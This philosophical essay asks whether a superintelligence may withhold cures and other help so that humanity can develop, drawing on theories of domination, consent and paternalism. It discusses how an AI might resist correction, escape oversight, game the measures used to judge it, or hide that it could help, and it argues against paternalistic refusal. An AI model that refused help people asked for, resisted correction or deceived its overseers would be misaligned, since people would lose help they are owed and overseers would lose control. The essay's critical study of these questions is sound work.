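A superintelligence that left humans to solve most of their own problems would interfere with them less, but by Pettit's standard it would dominate them no less if it could end that restraint at will. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

Restraint could increase the helper's power. If a superintelligence publishes the formula for a cure, it can't take the formula back. If it keeps the formula secret for the good of human medicine, it has power over everyone who needs the cure. Parents avoid this problem because their restraint usually ends with the child taking control. When a father makes his daughter save for a bicycle, the bicycle is hers once she buys it.

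Restraint does help indirectly by republican standards, because people who still run their own farms, courts and hospitals are better able to refuse a helper's terms. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so this could reduce it somewhat, but only while those institutions could manage without the helper, and only if the helper could not simply remove them.

### Binding a stronger party

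Ordinary citizens are weaker than their governments too. Tocqueville wanted to protect them with a free press, private associations, courts open to the humblest person, and formal procedures that slow the strong down. These protections depend on people being collectively strong enough to make officials respect them, and humans may not be strong enough to make a superintelligence respect them.

Rost considers the Roman dictator the closest historical parallel to a powerful agent that accepts limits. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The arrangement worked when the dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. A superintelligence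 might meet none of these conditions.

Central banks show how overseers can control experts whose reasoning they only partly follow. Legislators can question a bank's leaders, watch the inflation rate and replace the leaders if they do badly, so one check can fail without disabling the others. Rost argues that with a radically superior AI the checks would fail together, because they all require overseers who can judge its performance. This may be too pessimistic about simple results, since people could still count how many children die each year. But Rost also warns that a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

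Rost considers four reasons why a superintelligence might accept correction that it could resist, and finds none of them secure:

- It might value being open to correction. Making it so is part of the alignment problem, which remains unsolved.
- Engineers might build limits that no intelligence could get around. Nobody has demonstrated any at that level.
- It might be unable to escape. Rost says this contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence, though a brilliant mind could still lack the physical means. Giving it useful work would tend to supply them.
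- It might conclude for itself that keeping human trust is the best way to do its job. Humans would then depend on its continuing to think so, which is what Sparrow objects to.

Several superintelligences with different goals might restrain one another, and Rost thinks any workable arrangement would probably need this. Kant had a similar hope for states, and *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* quotes his preference for many independent states over one power "overgrowing the rest". With several superintelligences, humans would be like a small country among rival great powers. They could appeal to one AI against another, which would help them a good deal, but they would have little protection if the AIs came to an agreement.

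The arrangement Rost examines also requires humans to reauthorise the superintelligence at regular intervals. Its authority would presumably end unless people chose to extend it, which reverses the colonial default. But legislatures that saw it doing well might hand it more and more tasks, and each crisis would be a reason to let it exceed its mandate. Each of these decisions could be democratic and sensible. After thirty years, though, a vote against renewal might close hospitals that no human knew how to run. People could safely refuse renewal only if enough of them had kept up the skills to take over.

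## Consent to help and to its refusal

A vote to renew a superintelligence's mandate would show that most people accepted its power, but not that a woman with multiple sclerosis accepts its decision to refuse her a treatment so that human medicine can mature. If she has asked for the treatment, she has said the opposite. A helper that still wants to claim her consent must base that claim on what she said earlier, what she will say later, or what she would say if she were wiser.

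### Four kinds of consent

Nora moves to Lisbon and shares a flat with a friend who speaks perfect Portuguese. In a restaurant she asks him to translate the menu, and he refuses because he thinks she will learn faster without him. He could claim her consent in any of four ways:

- Actual consent: last week she told him to refuse whenever she asked.
- Later consent: a year from now, when she speaks the language well, she will tell him he was right.
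- Hypothetical consent: any reasonable person who was learning a language would accept such a rule.
- Extrapolated consent: Nora herself would accept it if she knew more, thought faster and had matured further.

Nora has said yes before her friend refuses to help only if her consent is actual. Later consent is a prediction until she gives it. Hypothetical and extrapolated consent are claims about what imaginary people would agree to, and they can conflict. If Nora came to Lisbon to surf and has no interest in languages, a reasonable language learner would still accept the rule, but a wiser Nora might tell her friend to read out the menu.

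Actual consent, given in advance, can justify refusing someone's later pleas. Gerald Dworkin's early essay *Paternalism* (not his later encyclopedia entry of the same name) takes an example from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus knew what the Sirens' song did to sailors, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to free him. Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse him even if he claims to have changed his mind, because he wanted to guard against that change. People could likewise ask a superintelligence to keep certain solutions from them, even if they later pleaded for them.

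Odysseus bound only himself, for a short time, against a danger he understood. A referendum that left a disease to human medicine for fifty years would also bind people who voted against it and people not yet born. Mill, whom Dworkin quotes, thought that a person's judgement deserves less deference when she makes an irrevocable decision about her distant future before she has any experience of the result. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) raises a harder case, in which a woman asks her doctor to end her life if she ever becomes senile and insists that he ignore any later objection. She becomes mildly senile and wants to live. Chwang finds no easy answer, but few doctors would want to act on her old instructions.

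### A parent's wager

Parents usually can't get this kind of advance permission from a small child. Dworkin describes them as wagering that the child will one day see the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls the child's later agreement "future-oriented consent" and offers it as a limit on what parents may do, since it counts against restrictions the child would never come to welcome.

The wager is a real test because the parents can lose it. By thirty, a daughter knows roughly what her parents knew about bedtimes and piano practice. She has friends who grew up in other families, and perhaps children of her own. If she says the piano lessons were a miserable waste of time, her parents have to take her seriously, because she can now judge that as well as they can.

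People who never catch up with a superintelligence may be unable to judge its refusals in hindsight. It might withhold a treatment for arthritis for twenty years, then explain that the delay had strengthened human science and so prevented a catastrophe three centuries later. People would know how much the arthritis had hurt, but they couldn't check the explanation. If they thanked the AI, they would be taking its word. They could still judge some refusals without being its equal. If it had refused to write children's school essays, those children could easily say as adults whether they were glad to be able to write.

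Even well-informed gratitude may not amount to consent. Chwang, who defends later consent, discusses a traveller who misses his flight because a gang knocks him unconscious. The plane explodes, and he is delighted to have missed it, but he can still press charges. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding what somebody did, to the point of giving up any claim to compensation. By that standard, people could love the civilisation that a superintelligence's restraint had produced and still hold that the superintelligence had no right to leave them ill.

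Critics of later consent also point out that a child might die before she can give it. Chwang replies that if prior consent can rest on reasonable expectations, later consent can too. A surgeon who has every reason to believe that her patient agreed is not to blame if somebody deceived her, and neither is a parent who has every reason to expect a child's approval. This reply is fair when the death is a freak accident, but it doesn't justify a superintelligence in withholding a cure for a fatal disease, because the deaths are then a predictable result of the refusal. The people with the strongest complaint would be dead before anyone asked them, and the survivors couldn't approve on their behalf.

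A helper might try to act without relying on later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if we stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, we don't act wrongly just because he condemns us for it. But that argument concerns people whose decisions are substantially impaired, for instance because they don't know about the danger. Wanting to be well is hardly an impairment, although Wikler's doubts about ordinary people's competence show how a superintelligence might treat it as one.

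The helper may also shape the approval. Chwang considers religious cults whose members restrict their children and teach them beliefs that will make them approve of the restrictions. Ordinary parents do something similar when they make a child work hard and teach him the value of hard work. If an adult is brainwashed, we can give more weight to what he thought before, but a young child had no earlier opinion. Chwang proposes looking at how the approval came about and discounting it if the cause bypassed the person's reasoning, though he leaves the details open.

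A superintelligence could pass that test too easily. If it understood people well enough, it might persuade almost anyone by argument alone, so their approval would come through their own reasoning and still be what the AI had aimed for. Its policy could also shape what people approve of without any attempt to persuade them. People who grow up among unsolved diseases, and whose heroes are the doctors who fight them, may come to think that a world without that fight would be shallow. A grown daughter can compare her upbringing with her friends', but if one superintelligence decides what help everybody gets, nobody will have grown up under a different policy.

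### Refusing someone who asks

Parents appeal to later consent because a toddler can't yet give ordinary consent. When a toddler asks her father to do up her coat, he has to decide for her, since she can't weigh a minute's frustration against the benefit of learning to do it herself. An adult who asks for help can weigh such things herself. A superintelligence that deals with adults can ask them what they want. If they ask for help, it can't substitute a forecast of their future opinion for the answer they have already given.

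The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* attributes to Mill the view that the burden of proof falls on those who oppose paternalism when the recipient is a child, and on those who favour it when the recipient is an adult of sound mind. The comparison with parents therefore fails in a way that makes restraint harder to defend, because refusing help that an adult has asked for overrides her wishes. Restraint can look modest and respectful because most objections to paternalism concern help that people don't want.

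It may still seem strange to say that a helper interferes with someone by doing nothing. Dworkin's early essay defined paternalism as interference with a person's liberty of action, and left out measures that don't restrict liberty. The three conditions in his later encyclopedia entry cover omissions, but he admits that the interference condition is hard to state precisely. He imagines a wife who hides her own sleeping pills because her husband might use them to kill himself. She acts without his consent and for his good, but Dworkin leaves open whether she limits his liberty or autonomy.

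The philosopher Seana Shiffrin avoids this difficulty by defining paternalism without requiring a loss of liberty. On her account, a helper acts paternalistically when she puts her own judgement or agency in place of another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's business, because she thinks hers is better. This explicitly includes omissions. In one of her examples, a person declines to help a friend build some shelves because she thinks it would be better for him to manage without her. He is still free to build them or ask somebody else, but she has put her judgement about whether he should get help in place of his.

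Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, gives a similar example. Martha won't help Mary with a maths problem because she believes Mary will benefit from working it out alone. Hausman calls this paternalistic even though it doesn't limit Mary's freedom, and says the same of politicians who would cut unemployment insurance for the good of the unemployed. Martha's refusal also saves her some trouble, so her motives may be mixed. Hausman suggests asking whether the helper would have acted the same way if the other person's good had been the only reason. By that test, a superintelligence that refused a request because it was short of computing power would not be acting paternalistically, though one with computing power to spare might be.

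The motive matters because people can omit the same thing for different reasons. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, imagines a host who serves no dessert. If he is short of money, his guests have nothing to resent. If he thinks they are getting fat, he is being paternalistic. Cornell thinks paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the other person can't make good judgements for herself. He doesn't think the motive explains what is wrong with it.

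A superintelligence might reply that it does judge better than people do, so it isn't insulting them. But Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that respect for people as reasoning agents requires deference even when they reason imperfectly. If only perfect reasoners deserved deference, nobody would deserve it. He regards paternalism as a strong objection that a large enough benefit can outweigh, and he thinks its strength depends on how the helper intrudes. A friend who wants him to be thrifty might insist that he buy her no birthday present, or might disable the pop-up adverts on his computer, and he considers disabling the adverts the more serious intrusion. Similarly, a superintelligence that openly declines a request intrudes less than one that hides that it could have helped.

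### Rob's car keys

A helper might accept all of this and answer that it never owed anyone help. A case in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) tests this answer. Fatima's doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. She ignores them. The band Napalm Death is playing in town tonight, and she can get to the concert only in her friend Rob's car. Rob knows she will take it with or without his permission, so he hides his keys to protect her hearing.

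If Rob had hidden Fatima's own keys, he would have violated her property rights. If she were ten years old and he were her father, Groll would see nothing wrong with stopping her. But she is an adult and the keys are Rob's, so on a common view he does her no wrong. He could have refused because he hates the band or wants to keep the car clean, and she would have had no grounds for complaint. It would be odd if refusing out of concern for her hearing wronged her when refusing for those reasons would not.

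Groll thinks it does. He argues that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. He thinks presents and surprise parties are usually harmless because people have implicitly authorised them. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, finds this unconvincing. Amy owes her colleague Sam no apology for buying him a book he will enjoy, even though mere colleagues haven't authorised each other to look after their welfare. She treats him badly only if he has asked people not to give him books, because she then ignores a decision that was his to make. So Sheintul thinks the wrong lies in taking over another adult's decisions. She doesn't commit to saying that adults have a right against this, but thinks such a right would explain Rob's case better than Groll's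 does.

Fatima could reasonably tell Rob that although the car is his, the hearing is hers. Rob may not owe her the car and still have a poor reason for refusing it. Either way, the wish she has stated matters a great deal. A superintelligence can justify holding back much more easily when nobody has expressed a wish than when someone has clearly asked for help.

The defence that Rob owes her nothing also depends on how much he would give up by lending his car. He would lose the use of it for the evening and risk a dent. Suppose instead that he is standing beside a swimming pool with a lifebelt at his feet while a stranger drowns. Hardly anyone would excuse him for keeping the lifebelt because it was his, or because he thought the stranger needed the swimming practice. A superintelligence that could release a cure with a few seconds' computing is much closer to the second case than to the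 first.

Being able to help easily doesn't always create a duty to help. The AI could supply the last word in a crossword with almost no effort, but a person who has to go without it suffers very little. The duty seems to grow with the harm that help would prevent and shrink with the burden on the helper, so a helper that bears almost no burden has the weakest excuse for refusing when people need help most. It can still refuse to help someone poison his neighbour, since that refusal protects the neighbour and isn't paternalistic.

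Rob also differs from a superintelligence because nobody made him to lend cars. A pharmacist on duty can't turn away a valid prescription because she thinks the customer should learn to live with pain. If people built a superintelligence to help them, using knowledge that earlier generations had gathered, its position would be more like the pharmacist's than Rob's. Rob also isn't the only person in town with a car, while a superintelligence might be the only place people could go for a cure.

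### What people would agree to

Even when an adult asks for help now, a helper can still appeal to what she would say under better conditions. Dworkin develops this idea of hypothetical consent. People know they are ignorant about many things and sometimes weak-willed, so he thinks it prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" that let the state protect them from themselves. Since nobody knows in advance what measures this will involve, he compares the agreement to a blank cheque and looks for limits on it.

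He thinks rational people would most plausibly agree to restrictions on choices that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, choices made under great pressure, and choices whose dangers people don't properly appreciate. They might accept a compulsory waiting period before suicide, for example, but not an absolute ban. They would be most willing to accept paternalism that protects their ability to make and carry out their own decisions. He adds that the authorities must meet a heavy burden of proof, and that if they could achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must do so even at great expense.

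Sensible people might agree to some restraint, such as an AI occasionally making them find their own way home or check a bill by hand, much as they put up with fire drills. They would be unlikely to agree to it withholding a cure for dementia, because dementia destroys the ability that the policy is meant to protect. Dworkin's second safeguard is also unusually demanding for a superintelligence, which could nearly always invent a harmless way for people to practise.

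Extrapolated consent depends on the particular person. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for box A, would ask for box B if he knew that the diamond was there. Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain Fred's extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now:

- At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained it. Box B is an example.
- At medium distance, he would need a long education and a good deal of argument, after which the answer would seem obvious.
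- At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible, however patiently someone explained it.

In Yudkowsky's medium-distance example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

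In these terms, Yudkowsky's rule for friends allows only short-distance guesses. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," Yudkowsky thinks that settles it, and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. But suppose a powerful genie warns Fred that his wish will kill him, Fred tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. So he would let a superintelligence refuse some requests that a friend would have to respect. His example only covers a refusal that saves Fred's life, though, and refusing Fred a cure might kill him.

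Yudkowsky also suggests that warnings should keep their force over longer distances than instructions. Imagine an 80 per cent chance that humanity's unimaginably distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. He says this probably wouldn't justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (Later in the same essay, he demotes his rules about influence from the basic design to one guess about what a pleasant future might contain.)

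Withholding a cure so that civilisation can develop in one particular way asks sick people to endure years of illness for reasons they may never understand. A defender of restraint could present this as heeding a warning from humanity's wiser future selves that we will regret receiving the cure, but it is much more like filling sick people's lives with cheesecake. By Yudkowsky's own standard, an AI would need to be very confident in its extrapolation before it withheld the cure for this reason.

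Extrapolating a person's consent is most trustworthy when she would agree as soon as somebody explained, but in those cases the AI can usually explain and ask. When explaining wouldn't get her agreement, the AI has the least right to assume it. Extrapolated consent is therefore most useful for people who can't answer, such as an unconscious patient. It does little to justify refusing help to a woman who is awake and has just heard the explanation.

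Dworkin similarly warns against some philosophers' claim that coercing people doesn't really oppose their will, because they would choose the same thing if they were fully rational. He sees nothing to gain from hiding the interference this way. If a superintelligence turns someone down for her own good, it should admit that it is refusing her, whatever it believes a wiser version of her would say.

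### The patient and the researcher

In the cases so far, each person has had only herself to consider. Now suppose Ana has a disease that will kill her within two years. Ben has studied it for twenty years, thinks he is about ten years from a cure, and longs to find it himself. A superintelligence already has the cure. Ana asks for it today, and Ben asks the AI not to reveal it.

Ben is entitled to refuse help for himself. If he doesn't want to hear the answer, the AI probably shouldn't tell him, just as you wouldn't tell a friend how her detective novel ends. But he can't agree on Ana's behalf that she should stay ill, because decisions about her health and body belong to her, if they belong to anyone.

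An AI that withheld the cure from Ana for Ben's sake wouldn't even be treating her paternalistically, since she wouldn't benefit. Dworkin uses the term "impure paternalism" for measures that protect one group by also restricting another, such as a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. He thinks such measures may need stronger reasons than usual, because some of the people who lose their liberty don't lose it for their own good. Ana would lose far more than a cigarette manufacturer does. Even if the AI said it was acting for humanity, which includes her, she would die before humanity matured.

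The AI also doesn't seem to need Ben's consent before it publishes. When a rival laboratory finds a cure first, a researcher may be heartbroken, but nobody thinks the rival should have asked for permission. Unlike a rival laboratory, a superintelligence might win every race, and researchers would then lose a way of life as well as a prize. That loss is serious, but much smaller than the deaths of everyone who has the disease. Ben could have the stronger case if less were at stake. If Ana were merely curious whether a mathematical conjecture was true, for example, it might be reasonable to ask her to wait a few years while mathematicians worked on it.

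The AI could help only those who opt in. This works well for help that it can give to one person at a time, such as translating Nora's menu, but a published solution is available to everybody. Ten million patients and a thousand researchers will almost certainly include somebody who asks for the solution and somebody who objects to it. Whether one request is enough to release it or one objection is enough to block it, a single person decides for everyone else.

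If the AI instead treated Ana privately and published nothing, other chemists could still analyse her pills, and the mere news that a cure existed would change Ben's search. Ana would also have to take a drug that no independent scientist had checked, which would make her consent less informed. Secrecy would leave every patient dependent on the AI and so increase its domination over them.

After publication, Ben could still avoid reading the paper and work out the cure for himself, just as people enjoy puzzles whose answers are printed at the back of the book. He might find it hard to avoid the news, and he would struggle to get a grant. He would also lose the chance to be first and the knowledge that patients needed him, but he could have kept those only while Ana stayed ill.

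Researchers could do better by making an agreement among themselves. Dworkin discusses laws that limit the working week to forty hours. Workers may all want the limit, though each would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it. Following Mill, he points out that such a law isn't paternalistic when it carries out people's own judgement of their interests. Mathematicians might be in the same position if nearly all of them wanted to work unaided but feared falling behind colleagues who used the AI. They could ask it to refuse them all, much as professional Go players keep programs out of their tournaments. Such an agreement binds only the people who make it, so medical researchers couldn't use one to bind Ana.

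### What ants could agree to

Ana understands what she is asking for, but a superintelligence might also be able to do things for people that they couldn't understand well enough to accept or refuse. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, explores this problem with humans in the place of the superintelligence. It is a series of imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts.

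In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes. In another, the humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. If humans had to wait for an ant's informed consent, they could never give it the medicine that would save its life.

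Acting without any such limit is also dangerous. In another memoir, the humans find it so satisfying to kill anteaters in defence of the ants that they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans spear them. The ants would hate this arrangement if they understood it, but nobody can explain it to them.

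Doing nothing would avoid harms like the anteater farm in these stories, but ants can no more consent to going without an antifungal than to receiving one. If humans withheld it so that ants could develop their own medicine, they would be acting on a theory that no ant could understand, and the colonies would still collapse.

The most careful of Conitzer's humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. The Council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because an ant that understood such options would have to be a different kind of creature. He thinks that if the Council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus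 their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants more than the ants' own.

Humans may be better placed than ants. Conitzer considers that a superintelligence might not be so far beyond us, and that people could still contribute usefully to its decisions with a lot of effort and help. He sees no reason to be confident of this, and mentions that a century of work on quantum physics has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it. But people can often understand a result without understanding the method. Doctors still don't fully know how general anaesthetics work, yet patients consent to them because they know what the drugs are for and roughly what can go wrong.

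Someone could consent to a superintelligence's cure on the same basis, but would find it harder to consent to the AI withholding one. A man who can't walk understands what it would mean to walk again, and afterwards he can tell whether the treatment worked. If the AI proposes to leave him as he is so that civilisation will be wiser in three hundred years, he has to agree while still unable to walk, and he can't check whether the benefit will come.

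## When an unsolved problem becomes a staged lesson

Suppose a man can't walk because nobody knows how to repair his spine. Then a superintelligence works out how, but leaves him untreated so that human medicine can mature. His injury is the same as before, but it is now part of its plan for educating humanity.

A staged lesson is a difficulty that a helper could easily remove but leaves in place for the recipient's benefit. The father who hid his daughter's self-fastening shoes so that she would practise tying laces staged a small one.

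Other difficulties can look just like staged lessons to the people who face them. In 1700 nobody could cure tuberculosis, so nobody was holding back the cure. A woman who walks up a mountain beside a working cable car has chosen the harder way because she likes it. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman uses Bernard Suits's description of such pursuits as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits called them games, though he included expeditions to the South Pole. A marriage counsellor who hears the couple next door arguing might well be able to help, but stays out of it because their marriage is none of her business.

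We can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen if the person asked for help, or if the difficulty stopped doing her any good.

| Kind of difficulty | If she asks for help | If it stops doing her any good |
|---|---|---|
| A problem nobody can solve | Nobody can give it | It stays |
| A game with chosen rules | She can have it, but the game is over | She can stop playing |
| A problem left alone out of respect | The helper helps | The helper still waits for her to ask |
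| A staged lesson | The helper refuses, at least for a while | The helper removes it |

It also matters how easily the helper could have helped. A doctor who can't see a patient until Thursday because her clinic is full isn't trying to teach him patience. And the recipient's agreement can turn a staged lesson into a game. Nora's friend in Lisbon stages a lesson if he decides on his own not to translate the menu, but if Nora told him to refuse, he is only enforcing her rule.

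### Why human helpers leave slack

People rarely have to worry that another person has staged all their difficulties. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* explains why: someone who helps you steers your future in roughly the direction you would steer it yourself, but a human helper can't steer very precisely. A father can pay for his son's law degree and call an old friend at a good firm. He can't foresee the exam questions or make the partners like his son, so much still depends on what the son does. Yudkowsky calls this leftover room "slack". Parents are the closest thing people have known to a more intelligent caretaker, and even they can't predict the future or manage their children in fine detail.

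Even human help can be too much. Yudkowsky's example is a child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, who could do many things but may not want any of them enough to try, though he adds that not every overhelped child turns out this way. He distinguishes the familiar worry, that people may stop using their own strength because they believe help is so reliable, from the danger that help may be so strong that what happens to people no longer depends on their choices. No parent or donor has ever had that much control, so we can't learn from the aid trials what it would be like.

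A helper might try to keep people alert by threatening not to rescue them and then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky says this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank. A superintelligence could probably lie more convincingly, but he objects that people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

A superintelligence could close many of the gaps that a parent can't avoid leaving, and if it left any of those open, it would be by choice. But some difficulties might be beyond its power to remove, so we couldn't assume that every remaining one, from a missed train to an unproved theorem, was staged.

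That goes too far. A superintelligence could not let both players win the same chess match, and it might stay out of a failing romance for the same reason as the marriage counsellor. But people might be unable to tell which difficulties it could not remove and which it had chosen to leave. If the AI told them it could not cure a disease, they would have to take its word for it, and a researcher who suspected it of withholding a cure might lose heart even if it had none.

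### The smaller gift that controls more

A superintelligence could leave people some slack by not tailoring its help to a result it had already chosen. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two gifts of money. In the first, an AI wants Rosa to end up with at least $1,000,000, foresees that she will earn $999,750 by herself, and gives her $250. In the second, a different AI gives her $1,000,000 outright and leaves her to earn her $999,750 on top.

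The AI that gave $250 seems to have interfered much less, since it supplied only 0.025 per cent of what Rosa ended up with, while the other supplied about half. But it also matters what each would have given her if it had foreseen that she would earn less.

| Earnings the AI foresees | Top-up gift | Rosa's total | Flat gift | Rosa's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
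| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If Rosa earns *e* dollars, up to a million, the top-up AI gives her 1,000,000 − *e*, so her total is always $1,000,000. With the flat gift, her total is 1,000,000 + *e*, so every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. The top-up works like a welfare benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar earned, except that the AI makes the deduction in advance.

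Yudkowsky considers the obvious reply that once the AI has handed over $250 and left, Rosa will have only $250 if she stays in bed. That is true if we keep the gift fixed and change only what Rosa does. But if we keep the AI's policy fixed and imagine a lazier Rosa, the AI would have predicted her laziness and given her more. (Yudkowsky connects this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a very good predictor has already acted on its forecast of your choice.) The reply is right that Rosa worked for her money, but it doesn't show that she had any say in the total, because the AI had settled that before she started.

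A harder objection involves another AI, which wants Rosa to have exactly $1,999,750. It foresees that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $1,000,000. She gets the same gift, does the same work and ends up with the same money as she would with the generous AI. The difference is that this AI chose her total. So how far Rosa has lived by her own efforts seems to depend on how the AI decided, which she never sees. A character in Yudkowsky's essay asks how an AI is supposed to help anyone with preferences like that.

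He answers that people sometimes care only about getting a result and sometimes also care about how they get it. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind whether he or the AI cured it. But he cares about making his own way in life, and he thinks a helper should respect that even if it makes helping more complicated.

A reader commenting on *Free to Optimize* suggests clarifying the point by asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. The preference then seems much less strange. Suppose one teacher gives every pupil a B and another grades the essays after reading them. A girl who gets a B from both could reasonably mind that only one grade depends on what she wrote. She can discover the difference by asking her classmates what they got. Rosa can't easily check, because a single gift looks the same whichever rule produced it.

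The example also raises a problem for good teaching, because the tutor in the pyramid experiment acted rather like the top-up AI, giving each child just enough help to finish. Human tutors misjudge how much help to give often enough that some children fail and others do better than expected. A tutor who never misjudged could make sure that every pyramid was finished on time, whatever the child did. The child would still learn to stack blocks, but would have no say in whether the pyramid got built. In the same way, the more carefully a superintelligence managed its lessons, the less their results would depend on the learners.

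### When the helper is God

Religious thinkers have faced the charge of staging for centuries, because an all-powerful God wouldn't leave any gap by accident. The philosopher John Hick gave a well-known answer in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He borrowed a phrase from the poet Keats and described the world as a place for "soul-making". In outline, he argues:

1. God wants people to become good and to come to God freely, and doesn't only want them to be comfortable.
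2. Goodness that people develop through hard choices is worth more than goodness they were created with.
3. People can develop it only in a world with real dangers and temptations.
4. So a loving God has a reason to leave dangers and temptations in the world.

Hick compared God to a parent, who wants more for a child than pleasure. He thought that people who ask why God didn't make a paradise are instead picturing someone who builds a cage for a pet and wants it to be as pleasant as possible. He argued that if nobody could ever come to harm, nobody could be brave, and people would have few chances to be kind.

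John Hick admitted that a great deal of suffering crushes people and teaches them nothing, but argued that if every misfortune had an obvious purpose, people would have less reason to pity and help each other. He also believed that soul-making continues after death. A superintelligence that leaves a six-year-old girl to die of leukaemia can't promise her that. And if suffering teaches people only while they don't recognise it as a lesson, the AI would have to hide what it was doing.

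The philosopher William Rowe argued in 1979 that some suffering seems to have no point. He imagined a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies there for days before it dies, with nobody around to learn anything from it. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that even if God had a good reason for such suffering, we shouldn't expect to see it. If the gap between God's wisdom and ours is roughly the gap between an adult's and a one-month-old baby's, we would understand God's purposes about as well as the baby understands its parents'.

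Rowe turned the parent analogy against belief in God. When a child goes through painful treatment she can't understand, loving parents stay beside her and tell her they love her. But many people have suffered terribly without any sense that God was with them. If God is like a parent, Rowe thought, that silence is itself evidence against God's existence.

Rowe's reply is an even stronger objection to a silent superintelligence, since nobody doubts that an AI can talk. Even if it couldn't explain its reasons, it could say that it had the cure and was withholding it. Patients who found out from someone else would have good reason to doubt that it meant well.

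Wykstra's comparison of humans to one-month-old babies also creates a problem for defenders of staged lessons, because parents don't set lessons for babies that young. They feed them and keep them warm. If humans were similarly unable to grasp a superintelligence's reasons, the example of good parents would suggest doing nearly everything for them. If the gap were smaller, the superintelligence could explain its reasons and ask them first. A defender could say that humans are more like six-year-olds, who can learn to spell before they understand why spelling matters. That may be true, but it wouldn't justify letting people die for the sake of a lesson, since good parents wouldn't do that to a six-year-old either.

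### What staging spoils

People working on a hard problem value having something real depend on the result, doing original work, building skill, and not being deceived. A staged lesson might spoil these things, and how badly depends on the lesson. Suppose a superintelligence has proved a famous conjecture. It could tell mathematicians that it has a proof but withhold it while they look for their own (a disclosed exercise), or it could let them think that nobody knows the answer (a secret one). In a third case, it has a cure for a fatal disease but leaves human researchers to find one themselves.

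| | Disclosed exercise | Secret exercise | Disease left uncured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | Modest | Modest | Very high, since people die |
| Originality | People can find a proof but can't be first | People can find a proof and wrongly think they are first | Researchers can find a cure but can't be first |
| Skill | Grows, except for judging what can be solved | Grows | Grows, though safer practice exists |
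| Honesty | Intact | Gone | Intact only if the AI admits it has the cure |

The stakes remain real when a lesson is staged. If the AI never releases the cure, patients live or die according to how well the researchers do, as they would if no AI existed. A swimming instructor who pushed strangers into a lake would give his trainees real lives to save, and they could be proud of saving them, but he would have put those lives in danger. He could prevent any drownings by standing ready to dive in himself, but then the strangers' lives would no longer depend on the trainees. A helper that stages a dangerous lesson must always choose between letting people come to harm and making its pupils' efforts matter little.

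Deciding whether to step in is easier when little is at risk. If a walker takes a wrong turning, an AI could let her lose an hour without doing her much harm. But problems with such small stakes might not give everyone enough meaning. One reader told Lederman that most people can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman disagreed, and mentioned his own rock climbing, which he says he isn't particularly good at.

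Lederman feared, among other things, that AI would take away the chance to be first. He grew up admiring Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier. Lederman reasoned that if machines make every discovery, people can no longer live the kind of life he was brought up to want.

Lederman changed his mind after thinking about Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, he says, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because Fleming relieved an enormous amount of suffering and the alien didn't. He concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as the discoverer's joy, understanding, or the lives saved.

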